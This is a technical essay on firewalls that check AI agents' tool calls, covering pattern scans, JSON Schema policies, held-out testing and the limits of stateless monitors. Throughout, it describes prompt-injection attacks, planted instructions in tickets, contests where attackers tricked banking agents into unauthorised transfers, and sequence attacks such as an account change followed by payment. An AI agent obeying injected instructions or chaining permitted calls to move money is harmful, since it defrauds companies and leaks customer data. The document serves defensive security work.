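Some agents have to work with text that looks like an attack. In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) tested agents that assist security analysts. In one task, the agent had to extract indicators of compromise, such as web addresses and file fingerprints linked to an attack, from logs and tickets where the researchers had planted misleading instructions. The researchers then applied a broad filter that deleted every line containing a phrase that looked like such an instruction.

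The filter made the results worse for all four models. Each figure below is the attack success rate over 64 cases:

| Model | No filter | Broad filter | Filter that preserves indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.1% | 59.4% | 9.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7.8% | 60.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6% | 53.1% | 3.1% |

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares count an attack as successful whenever the agent fails at its task, so missing an indicator counts even if the agent ignored the planted instruction. The increase therefore doesn't show that the filter made agents more likely to follow planted instructions. The researchers attribute it to the filter removing text that the agent had to find. The filter also cut each item to 400 characters, which may explain some of the loss. The harm to the security team is similar whether the agent obeyed the attacker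 or just missed the evidence, because a malicious address that the agent never reports may stay unblocked.

The same filter helped when the agent didn't need the deleted lines. It reduced attack success from 23.4% to 6.3% when Claude wrote incident summaries, and from 12.5% to 4.7% when Claude recommended a response. The damage to extraction came from applying one broad filter to every task. Filters that take the task into account can also work for extraction. One such filter, DataFilter, recovered 94.5% of the indicators in a separate set of public security data, slightly more than StateFence's 94.0%.

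These percentages don't carry over to Aegis, because StateFence's filter changes what the agent reads, whereas Aegis checks what the agent asks a tool to do. But Aegis probably has the same underlying problem. A security agent has to put suspicious strings into its own calls, for example to search the logs for a malicious command or to record that command in a ticket, and a scanner that looks only at the text may stop both calls.

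### Keeping the patterns and narrowing them

Patterns remain attractive because they are quick to check. In a test of 1,000 calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These figures include the trip to the gateway and the policy check. Yuan and colleagues say a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice the delay. A gateway in another data centre would add network time.

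Pattern checks are also repeatable and easy to audit. After changing a rule, a team can rerun old calls and see which decisions differ. When Aegis stops a call, the record includes the pattern that matched. A language model could use more of the context, but it would add time and cost to every call, and its answers might vary.

Because the record shows both the pattern and the tool, a team can make an exception for that combination and leave the pattern on elsewhere. For the support agent, these might be:

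- **`query_db`:** Turn off the `OR` pattern, keep the stacked-query pattern, and give the tool a database account that can only read the tables it needs.
- **`send_email`:** Ignore email addresses, but keep the patterns for Social Security and card numbers.
- **`write_summary`:** Log prompt-injection phrases without holding the call, provided that only people read the notes. If another agent reads them later, a quoted instruction could redirect that agent.

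An exception also applies to attackers, so each one should cover as little as possible.

Yuan and colleagues recommend this approach for the six false positives, using server-side overrides for particular tools. But they also say that argument content takes precedence over such overrides when Aegis classifies a call. If the same order applies to risk ratings, Aegis would still stop the query because of the `OR` match. After setting an override, the team should therefore check on a test database that Aegis allows one of the team's own `OR` queries and still blocks a stacked query.

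## Checking a call against a schema and per-call rules

Unlike the pattern scan, the next stage of the Aegis gateway receives each call with its field names intact. It checks the call against rules written in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing which data is valid. These rules can limit who may receive an email or how large a payment may be, but a harmful call can still pass if the schema is too broad.

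### How Aegis applies a policy

In Yuan and colleagues' design, each policy consists of a JSON Schema, a risk level and the category of calls it covers. Aegis uses AJV, a JSON Schema validator, to compile each schema once into a checking function and keeps it in memory for later calls. The gateway checks each policy separately, so a company can add one without rewriting the others.

The schema in the paper's read-only database policy looks like this:

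```json
"not": {
  "properties": {
    "query": {
      "pattern": "INSERT|UPDATE|DELETE|DROP|ALTER|CREATE|TRUNCATE"
    }
  }
}
```

The inner part describes a call whose `query` contains one of seven commands, and `not` turns the description into a prohibition. As printed, the policy has three faults:

- The pattern is case-sensitive and SQL commands aren't, so the policy misses the same commands in lower case.
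- The pattern also matches inside longer words, so the policy blocks a harmless query on a column named `CREATED_AT`.
- The policy blocks every database call that has no `query` field. Rules under `properties` apply only to fields that are present, so a call without `query` satisfies the inner part and `not` rejects it.

Someone would soon notice the third fault, because legitimate calls would fail. If the author had instead put `not` one level deeper, next to the pattern, the rule would sound almost the same in English, but calls to a tool whose field is named `sql` would pass unchecked.

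Aegis also lets an administrator describe a policy in ordinary language and have a language model translate it into JSON Schema. *Progent* (2025), which introduces another firewall with JSON Schema policies, points out that models can write correct JSON without special training because they have seen so much of it. But a rule with correct syntax can still be wrong. Users will complain if it is too strict, but a rule that is too loose may go unnoticed until an attack succeeds.

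An administrator should therefore write test calls by hand, some that ought to pass and some that ought to fail, and run each draft against them. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an earlier system that regenerates its rules until they pass tests built from model-written examples. A model that misreads the policy could make the same mistake in the rules and in the examples, so the developers' separate, hand-written test suite is better evidence that the rules are correct. Progent uses a solver to check automatically whether a proposed update would permit anything new. By default, an update that would do so needs confirmation before it takes effect.

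Surapani and colleagues warn that if a model writes the policy that governs it, a manipulated prompt could lead it to widen its own permissions. *ToolFence* (2026) reduces this risk by drafting the policy from the user's request and the operator's tool descriptions, before the agent reads any outside data.

### A schema for send_email in three steps

Suppose the support agent's model requests four emails, of which only A should go out:

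| Call | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | `customer@example.com` | The reply about the refund |
| B | `customer@example.com`, plus an outside address in an extra `bcc` field | The reply about the refund |
| C | An outside address | A 40,000-character list of customers |
| D | An outside address | One customer's bank details, in two lines |

A first schema might declare only the fields and their types:

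```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "to": { "type": "string" },
    "subject": { "type": "string" },
    "body": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["to", "subject", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Calls A, C and D pass. Call B fails only because the last line sets `additionalProperties` to false. As *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) notes, an object schema accepts undeclared fields without that setting.

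The second version adds limits on length and format:

```json
"to": { "type": "string", "format": "email", "maxLength": 254 },
"subject": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 150 },
"body": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 2000 }
```

Now A and D pass, and C fails because its body is too long. The right limit depends on the tool. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a firewall that derives limits from the schema automatically, with 100 characters for fields whose names suggest free text, such as `note` or `comment`, and 50 for optional strings. Limits that tight would block many ordinary replies to customers. But a 2,000-character limit still leaves room for about 40 names and email addresses at 50 characters each, so it reduces how much one email can leak but doesn't prevent a leak.

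The `format` line may also do nothing. MCP tools use the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema unless they name another, and that version by default treats `format` as a note that a validator may ignore. A team can test whether its validator enforces `format` by sending a call with a malformed address.

The third version replaces the rule for `to` with an allowlist:

```json
"to": {
  "enum": ["customer@example.com", "billing@supplier.example"]
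}
```

Only A passes. D would also pass if it went to `customer@example.com`, even if the bank details belonged to someone else. Surapani and colleagues give a similar example, in which the body of a valid `send_email` call contains customer data from a different task. The attacker may also be on the list, since the support agent may need to answer anyone who files a ticket.

A fixed list works for an agent that writes to a few suppliers, but a support desk hears from new customers every day. The company could rebuild the list from its customer records each night. It could also replace `send_email` with a tool that takes a ticket number and a body, and let ordinary code look up the address. The model could still choose the wrong ticket, but it couldn't supply an address.

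*CapLite* (2026) takes the permitted values from the user's request. For tools that change something, it requires every argument to match a value in the request exactly, except for free text, dates, and fields with a fixed set of options. This works well when a user types "email the report to Dana at this address", but less well when the agent works through a queue of tickets, because no trusted user has named the recipients.

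### Syntactic, semantic and authorisation checks

Developers use the word "validation" for three different checks, and a product that performs one of them may not perform the others.

| Check | Question | A `pay_invoice` call it should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Does the tool exist, and do the arguments have the declared names and types? | The amount is a word instead of a number |
| Semantic | Is this the right tool, and do the values fit the task? | The model invented the invoice number |
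| Authorisation | May this agent do this to this target? | The invoice is real but exceeds the agent's limit |

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARC, a component that checks the syntax and semantics of a tool call before the tool runs. Fixed rules catch unknown tools, missing arguments and wrong types. One or more language models then check whether the agent chose a suitable tool, whether the argument values have a basis in the conversation, and whether the agent has skipped a step. If SPARC rejects a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which tries again.

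Wright and colleagues tested SPARC on airline customer-service tasks with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 47.0% to 48.5%, and the chance of succeeding in all four attempts at the same task rose from 26.0% to 30.0%. Nobody was attacking the agent, so these results measure reliability, not security. A semantic judge may even approve an attacker's call, because an account number from a malicious ticket does appear in the conversation.

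Reliability checks can also have the wrong defaults for a firewall. The semantic validator in *Gecko* (2026), a simulator for improving agents' tool calls, is instructed to ignore arguments that the schema doesn't declare and to accept a value when in doubt. These defaults avoid needless corrections in a simulator, but they would let call B through a firewall.

A semantic check doesn't always need a language model. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a tool that finds coding agents' mistaken calls by comparing each call with the files in the workspace. A schema can do something similar if it lists the values that exist. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) describes a factory agent answering a question about defects at the bonding station. The agent queried a station called `BOND-1`, but the real identifier was `S4`. The query returned nothing, and the agent reported excellent quality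 at the station, which had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

Chethan then ran 72 queries on simulated data from six industries, using Qwen3-32B. When the station, supplier and similar fields accepted any text, the model invented 31 identifiers (43%). When the schema listed the valid identifiers, the model invented none. The lists came with extra information about each item, but Chethan expects plain lists would have prevented most of the errors. The experiment covered only one model, and a list can't stop the model from choosing a real but wrong station.

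A tool call can have a valid format and sensible values but still be unauthorized. In *Before the Tool Call*, the Open Agent Passport checks the format and the agent's permission separately. Its refund policy first uses JSON Schema to check that the call has a numeric amount, a currency and a reason code. It then applies rules that compare those values with the limits in the agent's credential. Refunds of $50 and $50,000 both satisfy the schema, so only the rules can allow one and block the other.

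The paper reports a public contest to test this design, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Of 2,419 refusals, 1,453 were for actions outside the agent's permissions, 412 were for forbidden recipients and 173 were for malformed calls. In several sessions the attacker convinced the model that the transfer was legitimate, but the policy blocked it because the amount was too high or the recipient wasn't on the list of allowed recipients.

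The headline comparison is less informative. Attackers succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a restrictive one, but the paper doesn't report how many legitimate transfers the restrictive policy would have allowed. It also describes that policy inconsistently. In one passage the policy has no permitted actions and a limit of $0, and in another it allows transfers to listed recipients. If the first description is right, the policy would have refused every legitimate transfer too. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a mechanism that denies everything gets a perfect score against attacks. The paper's author also founded the company behind the system.

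Even a good authorisation rule can't determine why an agent made a call. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that reads a meeting invitation containing a request to email salary data to an outside address. A rule that permits only internal recipients blocks that email, but also blocks an outside email the user asked for.

### Schemas that don't match the tool

Every tool already has a published schema, but its main purpose is to help the model produce a call that works, so it may be too loose to use as the firewall's rule. Surapani and colleagues call many of these schemas under-specified, because a function such as `send_message` or `execute_command` may not restrict the recipient or the command, or mention side effects. They recommend splitting such tools by consequence, such as by separating drafting an email from sending it, or internal recipients from external ones.

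A schema can also become wrong when the tool it describes changes. Suppose `pay_invoice` takes amounts in pence and the firewall allows up to 500,000, or £5,000. If a developer changes the tool to take pounds, the same rule allows £500,000. The field's name and type haven't changed, so calls still pass every syntactic check.

To catch this kind of drift, Surapani and colleagues recommend tying each policy to a tool version and a hash of the tool's schema (a short fingerprint that changes when the schema does), and reviewing the policy whenever either changes. If the developer left the schema as it was, the change from pence to pounds would not alter the hash, so it would trigger a review only if the developer updated the version number. For a tool that moves money, a team should also run a few test calls after each release and check the amounts that arrive.

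A closed schema, one with `additionalProperties` set to false, makes some changes to a tool easier to notice. If the mail tool gains an `attachments` field, a closed schema rejects calls that use it until someone writes a rule, while an open schema lets the attachments through unchecked.

A rule can also fail because the same target can be written in more than one way. A file path may contain encoded characters, steps up to a parent folder, or links that lead elsewhere. A path could therefore satisfy a rule that requires it to begin with `/reports/` and still lead to another folder. To prevent this, the firewall has to decode the path, resolve it to a full path and follow any links before comparing it with the rule. JSON Schema can't do this, so other code must do it before validation.

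Email addresses need the same treatment, since capital letters in the domain don't affect delivery. If the firewall compares addresses without converting them first, an allowlist wrongly blocks a permitted address that is written differently, and a blocklist lets a forbidden one through. The tool should then receive the converted address that the firewall checked, because the two must agree on what the call contains, as *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* stresses.

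### Refusing or allowing by default

Aegis permits calls by default, so a newly connected tool works immediately, with only the general patterns and policies to stop misuse. With the Open Agent Passport, which refuses calls by default, the tool doesn't work until someone has decided what it may do.

But the default matters less than how much the rules allow. In the banking contest, the permissive policy accepted any recipient and set high limits. Under that policy, the Open Agent Passport allowed 581 of the 586 calls that reached it, although it refuses by default. A team that tires of adding recipients one by one may end up with a similar policy.

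Someone therefore has to maintain the lists. The Open Agent Passport's policies need manual updates. Chethan estimates that writing his factory lists takes 4 to 8 hours per industry, plus 1 to 3 days of research. His simulated plants had between 6 and 14 stations, whereas real plants can have hundreds or thousands of pieces of equipment. He suggests filling the lists from systems that already hold the data.

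Generating an allowlist from company records saves work, but the list is only as trustworthy as the records. If the firewall permits payments to any account in the supplier table, and the agent can edit that table with `change_payee_account`, the agent can add accounts to its own allowlist. The firewall should take its list from a source the agent can't change.

*Progent* divides the rules into two sets. A few general, handwritten rules apply first and stay fixed while the agent runs. Task-specific rules, which a model can draft, apply only to calls that the general rules don't decide. A security team could maintain the general rules, such as a ban on payments above a certain amount, and leave the task-specific rules to the people who run the agent.

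Some tools, such as a shell or a free-form SQL tool, can't have a narrow schema because their whole input is a program in a single string. A schema can limit the string's length and a pattern can forbid certain words, but neither shows what the program will do. It is usually better to replace such a tool with narrower ones. Chethan's factory agent used 12 analytics tools with prepared SQL, so the model supplied only values such as a station identifier. The support agent could have one tool that looks up an invoice by number and another that lists a customer's open tickets. An agent limited to such tools can't answer a question that nobody prepared a query for. If it needs to run arbitrary queries or commands, the limits have to come from a read-only database account or, for a shell, a sandbox.

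The company can also choose a different default for each tool, according to the harm a wrong call could do:

| Tool | Per-call rule | If the rule doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | A ticket number in the right format | Allow and log |
| `write_summary` | A length limit | Allow and log |
| `query_db` | Prepared queries with typed values | Refuse |
| `send_email` | Known recipients and a length limit | Hold for review |
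| `pay_invoice` | A known supplier and a maximum amount | Hold for review |
| `change_payee_account` | A known supplier and a valid account format | Hold every call |

Every call to the last tool needs a reviewer because the tool adds account numbers that aren't on file yet, so an allowlist of existing accounts would refuse every legitimate change. The reviewer can phone the supplier on a number the company already had and ask whether the change is real.

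## Testing the rules on attacks they were not written for

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' test. This is weak evidence that it would block new attacks, because developers often draw a firewall's rules and its test cases from the same examples. A held-out test avoids this problem by using cases collected after the rules are frozen. In one such test, a firewall that had stopped every attack during development let through more than half of the new ones.

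### Aegis's 48 attacks

Yuan and colleagues built their suite from earlier agent benchmarks and from techniques documented by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The last column below shows how high the true miss rate could be in each category despite the perfect score.

| Category | Blocked | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 11 of 11 | 28% |
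| Prompt injection | 11 of 11 | 28% |
| Shell injection | 8 of 8 | 37% |
| Path traversal | 7 of 7 | 41% |
| Sensitive files | 6 of 6 | 46% |
| Depth evasion (deeply nested attacks) | 3 of 3 | 71% |
| Data exfiltration | 2 of 2 | 84% |
| All | 48 of 48 | 7.4% |

To see where these limits come from, suppose a firewall misses a share m of all attacks. The chance that it stops n attacks drawn independently and at random is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of m at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

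m = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 48, this gives 7.4%. A firewall that missed 7.4% of attacks would still get a perfect score in one out of 40 such tests.

The 48 attacks aren't a random sample of those the firewall will face, so the limit doesn't hold. Six of the suite's seven attack categories are also categories of Aegis's patterns, and the seventh, depth evasion, tests the step that extracts text from the arguments. So the suite mainly measured whether each pattern matches the kind of attack it was meant for. No category covers a fraudulent change of bank account, for example. Aegis is also open source, so an attacker can read the patterns and try variants until one passes.

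Yuan and colleagues say that the test covers known categories and isn't exhaustive, and they leave larger and more varied benchmarks to future work. The 48 cases are still useful as a regression test, because a later version of Aegis that fails one of them no longer handles something it used to.

### From 0 of 228 to 23 of 42

Quincozes, Souza and colleagues, in *Who Guards the Guard?* (September 2026), measured how much a perfect score can change on new attacks. They used three tools, which read files, analyse web addresses and process tables in CSV format, and compared four setups:

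- **No firewall:** Everything passes unchecked.
- **Fixed rules:** Before a tool runs, rules check file paths, file types, web addresses and the length of the arguments. Afterwards, patterns neutralise known injection phrases, secrets and spreadsheet formulas in the tool's output.
- **Model guard:** A language model cuts the arguments down to what the task needs, then removes instructions from the tool's output. If the model doesn't return a valid answer, the original text goes through, so this setup fails open.
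- **Hybrid:** The fixed rules run first. A router then calls the model guard, but only if the text matches certain suspicious patterns.

The fixed rules are stateless, but because they also check outputs, they cover more than a firewall that checks only calls.

The development set had 19 attacks and 4 benign cases. The researchers ran each case twice with each of six guard models, which gave every setup 228 attack runs and 48 benign runs. They then froze the code and prompts, recorded a hash of each file, and wrote 42 new attacks and 20 benign cases. They ran the model guard and the hybrid on these new cases three times with each of four of the six models, because the other two had reached the provider's usage limits.

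| Setup | Development: attack runs that succeeded | Held-out: mean attack success rate | Held-out: attacks that succeeded at least once | Held-out: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firewall | 204 of 228 | 100% | 42 of 42 | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 36 of 228 | 54.76% | 23 of 42 | 100% |
| Model guard | 121 of 228 | 50.60% | 32 of 42 | 92.08% |
| Hybrid | 0 of 228 | 54.76% | 23 of 42 | 100% |

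Benign utility is the share of benign runs in which the content the task needed survived.

During development the hybrid looked clearly best. On the new cases it did exactly as well as the fixed rules, because its router called the model in 0 of 744 runs. The researchers had configured the router alongside the development attacks, and its patterns matched none of the new attacks or benign cases, even though some of the benign cases quoted injections. The hybrid had the same weakness as any pattern scan, because the model never checked an attack that didn't match the router's patterns.

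The new attacks were three variants of each of the 14 attack types already in the benchmark, so a different version of a familiar attack was often enough to get past the rules. Attacks of an unfamiliar type could get through even more often.

Quincozes and colleagues tested only the boundary between agent and tool. They counted an attack as successful if the harmful content or operation got past that boundary, which is why every new attack succeeded without a firewall. Their attack success rates therefore aren't comparable with those from the public competition on hijacking agents, which tested whole agents that can ignore an injected instruction.

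The study is also small. It appeared in an undergraduate research workshop, used one model provider and didn't include attackers who adapt to the defence. The team that designed the rules also wrote the new cases, and knowing the rules could have helped it write attacks that are unusually good at avoiding them. The drop from a perfect score is therefore more reliable than the 54.76% figure, which doesn't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

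### What the model guard added

The model guard had the lowest attack success rate on the new cases, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 38.69% to 62.70%, which includes the fixed rules' 54.76%, so the test doesn't show which is safer. The model guard also damaged some legitimate work, while the fixed rules left all 20 benign cases intact.

The model guard failed to return a valid answer in 33 of its 744 runs. According to the published counts, all 33 were attack runs, and the attack succeeded in each. If the guard had failed closed, attacks would have succeeded in 222 of 504 runs (44%) instead of 255, and no more benign runs in this test would have been blocked. Quincozes and colleagues report a rate of 47.13% with the failures left out, but they warn that it shouldn't replace the rate that includes them, because an attacker benefits as much from a failed check as from a wrong answer.

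The choice of model mattered as well:

| Guard model | Attack success, development | Attack success, held-out | Benign utility, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.4% | 38.10% | 88.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% | 42.86% | 80.00% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 36.8% | 59.52% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36.8% | 61.90% | 100% |

A team that chose its guard based on the development results would have picked one of the GPT-OSS models, which stopped the fewest new attacks. But there were only 19 development attacks, so the differences in the first column could easily be due to chance.

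The guard's design comes from an earlier paper, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which reported either no successful attacks or the lowest attack success rate on each of four public benchmarks. Quincozes and colleagues used their own implementation, models and measure, so their result doesn't refute those scores, but it does mean a buyer can't assume such a score will carry over to another installation.

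A hybrid that always calls the model might do better than either part alone, if the model catches attacks that the rules miss. Quincozes and colleagues didn't test one, but they suggest it for future work.

### Counting runs and counting cases

No attack succeeded against the hybrid in 228 development runs, but those runs covered only 19 different attacks, each repeated 12 times. Counting each attack once gives an upper limit of about 18% on the hybrid's miss rate, compared with about 1.6% if every run is counted separately.

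The fixed rules give the same answer every time, so repeating an attack on them adds little. The 36 successful runs against them were three attacks, all aimed at the guard itself, counted 12 times each. Similarly, the 204 successes without a firewall were 17 attacks. The other two attacks failed even without a firewall, so they didn't test the firewalls. Leaving them out raises the hybrid's limit to about 20%.

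Even that is far below the 54.76% that followed. The formula accounts for chance in random sampling, but not for the bias from testing on cases the developers saw while writing the rules, and adding more such cases wouldn't remove that bias.

For cases that someone else has collected, the formula shows how many a team needs. If the firewall stops them all, the upper limit on the miss rate is:

| Different attacks, all stopped | Upper limit |
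|---|---|
| 36 | 10% |
| 72 | 5% |
| 183 | 2% |
| 368 | 1% |

The fixed rules preserved all 20 benign cases, but by the same calculation, their false positive rate on cases of that kind could still be as high as 17%.

A language model's answers can vary, so it is worth running each test more than once. The study's 50.60% is the average of the success rates of 42 attacks. The number of attacks that succeeded at least once is closer to the risk from an attacker who can try again. By that measure, the model guard did worse than the fixed rules, with 32 successful attacks compared with 23. However, each attack had 12 tries against four different models, and a company would normally run only one model.

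### Rules tested on other people's attacks

*Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (Branco, Cogo and Medeiros, 2026) tested the default rules of ModSecurity, a web application firewall, on attacks from a separate source. The security scanner Burp generated 901 SQL injections against a practice website, and ModSecurity missed 109 of them (12.1%).

This test used the default strictness, which detects fewer attacks but produces fewer false positives. Many of the 901 inputs are probably close variants of one another, so the result is less precise than it would be with 901 independent inputs. *FlowSH* (2026) gives the same figures for the same scanner and website, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement. It also reports that its own detector recognised 77 of the 109 missed attacks and concludes that the detector outperforms ModSecurity. But a comparison using only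 attacks that ModSecurity missed can only favour the other detector, and FlowSH's reference data came from the same scanner.

ModSecurity had a better detection rate in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tested it at the same strictness level on five types of web attack. It caught 113 of 117 working attacks, missing 3.4%, but it also blocked 15 of 75 benign requests and 45 of 57 requests that looked like attacks but couldn't have worked. The attacks began as strings from public collections, which rule writers can also read, and this may explain part of the difference from Burp. Because a miss rate depends on both the rules and the attacks, a buyer needs to know which of each were used.

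Rules for agents can be even narrower. AgentSpec is a framework for hand-written rules on tool calls. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with settings such as banking and travel. AgentSpec rules written for one setting caught almost nothing in another, because a rule for the tool that posts to a Slack channel doesn't apply to the tool that sends email. *AgentBouncer* calls the attack success rate in its own AgentSpec test optimistic because the rules directly encode attack patterns from the benchmark.

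Hand-written patterns tend to miss attacks much more often than they raise false alarms. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports that 75 patterns for detecting prompt injection were right 99.2% of the time when they matched, but found only 14.1% of the attacks. These patterns scanned prompts, and attacks may vary less in tool calls.

Learned detectors also depend on their training examples. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors that scan tool outputs for injections. With false positives held at 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data had included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The detectors' ranking by attacks caught changed a lot between benchmarks, but their ranking by false positives was fairly stable between the two agent benchmarks. If the same is true of firewalls,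 a published false positive rate is a somewhat better guide than a published detection rate.

Some rules hold up on new cases. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) introduces rules that search the source code of agent software for security flaws. It tests them once, on 217 published flaws collected after the last rule was final. Together with the search engine's own checks, the rules found 66.8% or 75.1% of these flaws, depending on the engine. Both results were within four percentage points of those on the flaws used to write the rules. The new flaws came from the same stream of reports as the old ones, and nobody had designed them to avoid the rules. A firewall's rules may hold up similarly well against an agent's ordinary mistakes, but less well against an attacker who studies them.

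### Running a held-out test

The steps below can use the same copy of the agent as the coverage test.

1. **Freeze everything.** Save the rules, the settings, any prompts and the software version, and record a hash of each file.

2. **Have other people write the attacks.** Give them the list of tools and the harms the company fears, but not the rules. For the support agent, the harms would include customer records sent to an outsider and a payment to the wrong account. If nobody else is available, a language model can help. For *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a test of injection detectors on legal contracts, the researchers had a model write extra attacks without showing it their own. It is better still to use several sources and keep at least one completely separate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers of malicious prompts scored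 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. The score was AUC, a 100-point measure of how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless prompts.

3. **Run each attack without the firewall.** Remove any that fail, as two of the 19 development attacks did in the Quincozes study. Otherwise the firewall gets credit for stopping attacks that didn't work.

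4. **Add hard benign cases.** These are legitimate calls that resemble attacks. The 20 benign cases in the Quincozes study contained security terms, quoted injections, long reports and unusual characters. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows why such cases matter: three detectors with excellent scores on familiar data still flagged a substantial share of harmless inputs related to security. The set also needs ordinary work. In *AgentBouncer*'s test of AgentSpec, a rule that interfered with running small Python scripts made 25.87% of benign tool calls fail. Liu's method for collecting benign data is easy to copy. He replayed the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without a model, and a company can likewise replay logged calls that it knows were legitimate.

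5. **Check the effect, as in the coverage test.** Put a unique marker in the data that an attack tries to steal, then look for it in the test inbox or wherever it would arrive. The code that judges success shouldn't use the firewall's own patterns, or it will overlook the same attacks.

6. **Count by case and by type.** Report how many different attacks succeeded at least once and, for a firewall that uses a language model, how often each one did. A single total can hide a narrow detector. In the test on legal contracts, one detector flagged 29 of 280 harmful inputs, and 28 of the 29 had the same purpose. Benign cases need their own count, along with the benign task failure rate.

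7. **Log which layer decided.** For each call, record whether a pattern, a schema rule, a language model, a reviewer or a timeout settled it. Such a log would show at once that a router never calls its model. It would also show whether a firewall stopped an attack for the intended reason or only because the text was too long.

8. **Retire the cases after a fix.** Once the team changes a rule because of a missed attack, that attack becomes a development case, and only a new set can test the new rules. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, is open about this. His firewall reached the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 scenarios, but only after he had patched the rules in response to earlier misses, so he doesn't present the figure as a held-out result. On a separate set of 300 scenarios, four extra rules that matched the benchmark's invented web domains raised accuracy from 95.0% to 97.0%. Yang reports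 the lower figure as his main result, because a real installation would never use those four rules.

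## Testing with harmful sequences of permitted calls

The tests so far gave the firewall one harmful call at a time. In a sequence attack, no call is harmful on its own, so a firewall can do well on all of those tests and still let the attack through.

### Two thefts from the support desk

Suppose the company has switched off human review, so only the rules check the support agent's calls. The rules accept a change of bank account for any known supplier if the new account number has a valid format. They also accept any payment of up to £1,000 to a known supplier.

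The first theft starts with a ticket that seems to come from a printing firm and gives new bank details. The agent makes two calls:

1. `change_payee_account`, with supplier `SUP-17` and the new account number
2. `pay_invoice`, with supplier `SUP-17`, invoice `4471` and amount 900

The money goes to the attacker. The first call looks like any genuine change of account. The second contains no account number, because the tool pays into the account on file, so it is identical to the call that would have paid the real printing firm a day earlier.

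The second theft uses only one tool. The company pays another supplier a monthly fee of £900, and a hidden instruction makes the agent pay it ten times in one afternoon. Each payment is below the £1,000 cap, but the total is £9,000. A stateless firewall allows all ten payments because it checks each call without considering the earlier ones.

A lower cap wouldn't solve this. A cap of £500 would block the monthly fee, and the attacker could still take £9,000 in 18 payments. Aegis's limit of 100 requests a minute wouldn't help much either, since it would still allow £100,000 a minute in payments of £1,000.

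### Why no per-call rule can stop them

The problem applies to every stateless firewall, however good its rules are. Take a harmful sequence of calls c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. Suppose that for each call cᵢ there is a legitimate task Tᵢ that can't succeed without that call, with the same tool and the same arguments. Let f be any stateless firewall. Then one of two things must be true:

- **f allows every call in the sequence.** Its answer to each call doesn't depend on the calls before it, so the whole sequence goes through.
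- **f stops at least one call, cᵢ.** It then also stops cᵢ when the agent needs it for Tᵢ, so Tᵢ fails.

So f either allows the harmful sequence or breaks a legitimate task. The proof holds however f works, whether it is a list of patterns, a schema or a language model, as long as it receives only the call.

Randomizing the firewall's decisions doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose f allows call cᵢ with probability pᵢ, independently each time. Task Tᵢ then succeeds with probability at most pᵢ, and the attack succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If every legitimate task must pass at least 99% of the time, the bank-account theft succeeds at least 98% of the time and the ten payments at least 90%.

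Holding a call for review counts as stopping it until a reviewer decides. A reviewer may catch the attack, but f will also hold the same call in legitimate tasks, and someone has to review those holds.

The proof also depends on counting two calls as the same if the firewall receives identical information about both. A firewall that receives the name of the current task could allow account changes in one kind of task and payments in another. The bank-account theft would then include a call that the current task doesn't permit. Narrow rules for each task therefore reduce the number of harmful sequences that the proof covers.

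The people who write the firewall's rules can't tell the attacker's account number from the printing firm's next genuine one. For the proof, a task therefore counts as legitimate if nothing in the call or the rules could rule it out. That includes a task that puts the attacker's number on the firm's record, although no honest task would ever do so.

*Sequential Tool Attack Chaining* (2025) studies attacks on agents in which each tool call looks harmless on its own. Dang reports that Aegis let through up to 75% of the sequence attacks he constructed.

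### The older theory of monitors

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studied this limit for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program before it breaks a rule. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. Once a program has violated a safety property, nothing it does later can repair the violation.

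"Never pay into an unconfirmed account" is a safety property, but "Pay every invoice eventually" isn't, because an unpaid invoice could still be paid later. Basin et al. (2012) list access control based on a program's history among the policies in Schneider's class. A monitor with memory can therefore enforce rules against both thefts.

Schneider describes such a monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. If the current state has no move for the program's next step, the monitor halts the program. His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and it needs two states:

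| State | Reading a file | Sending a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allowed; moves to "file read" | Allowed | Allowed |
| File read | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

A stateless firewall is an automaton with one state. In this example, it would have to allow messages always or never.

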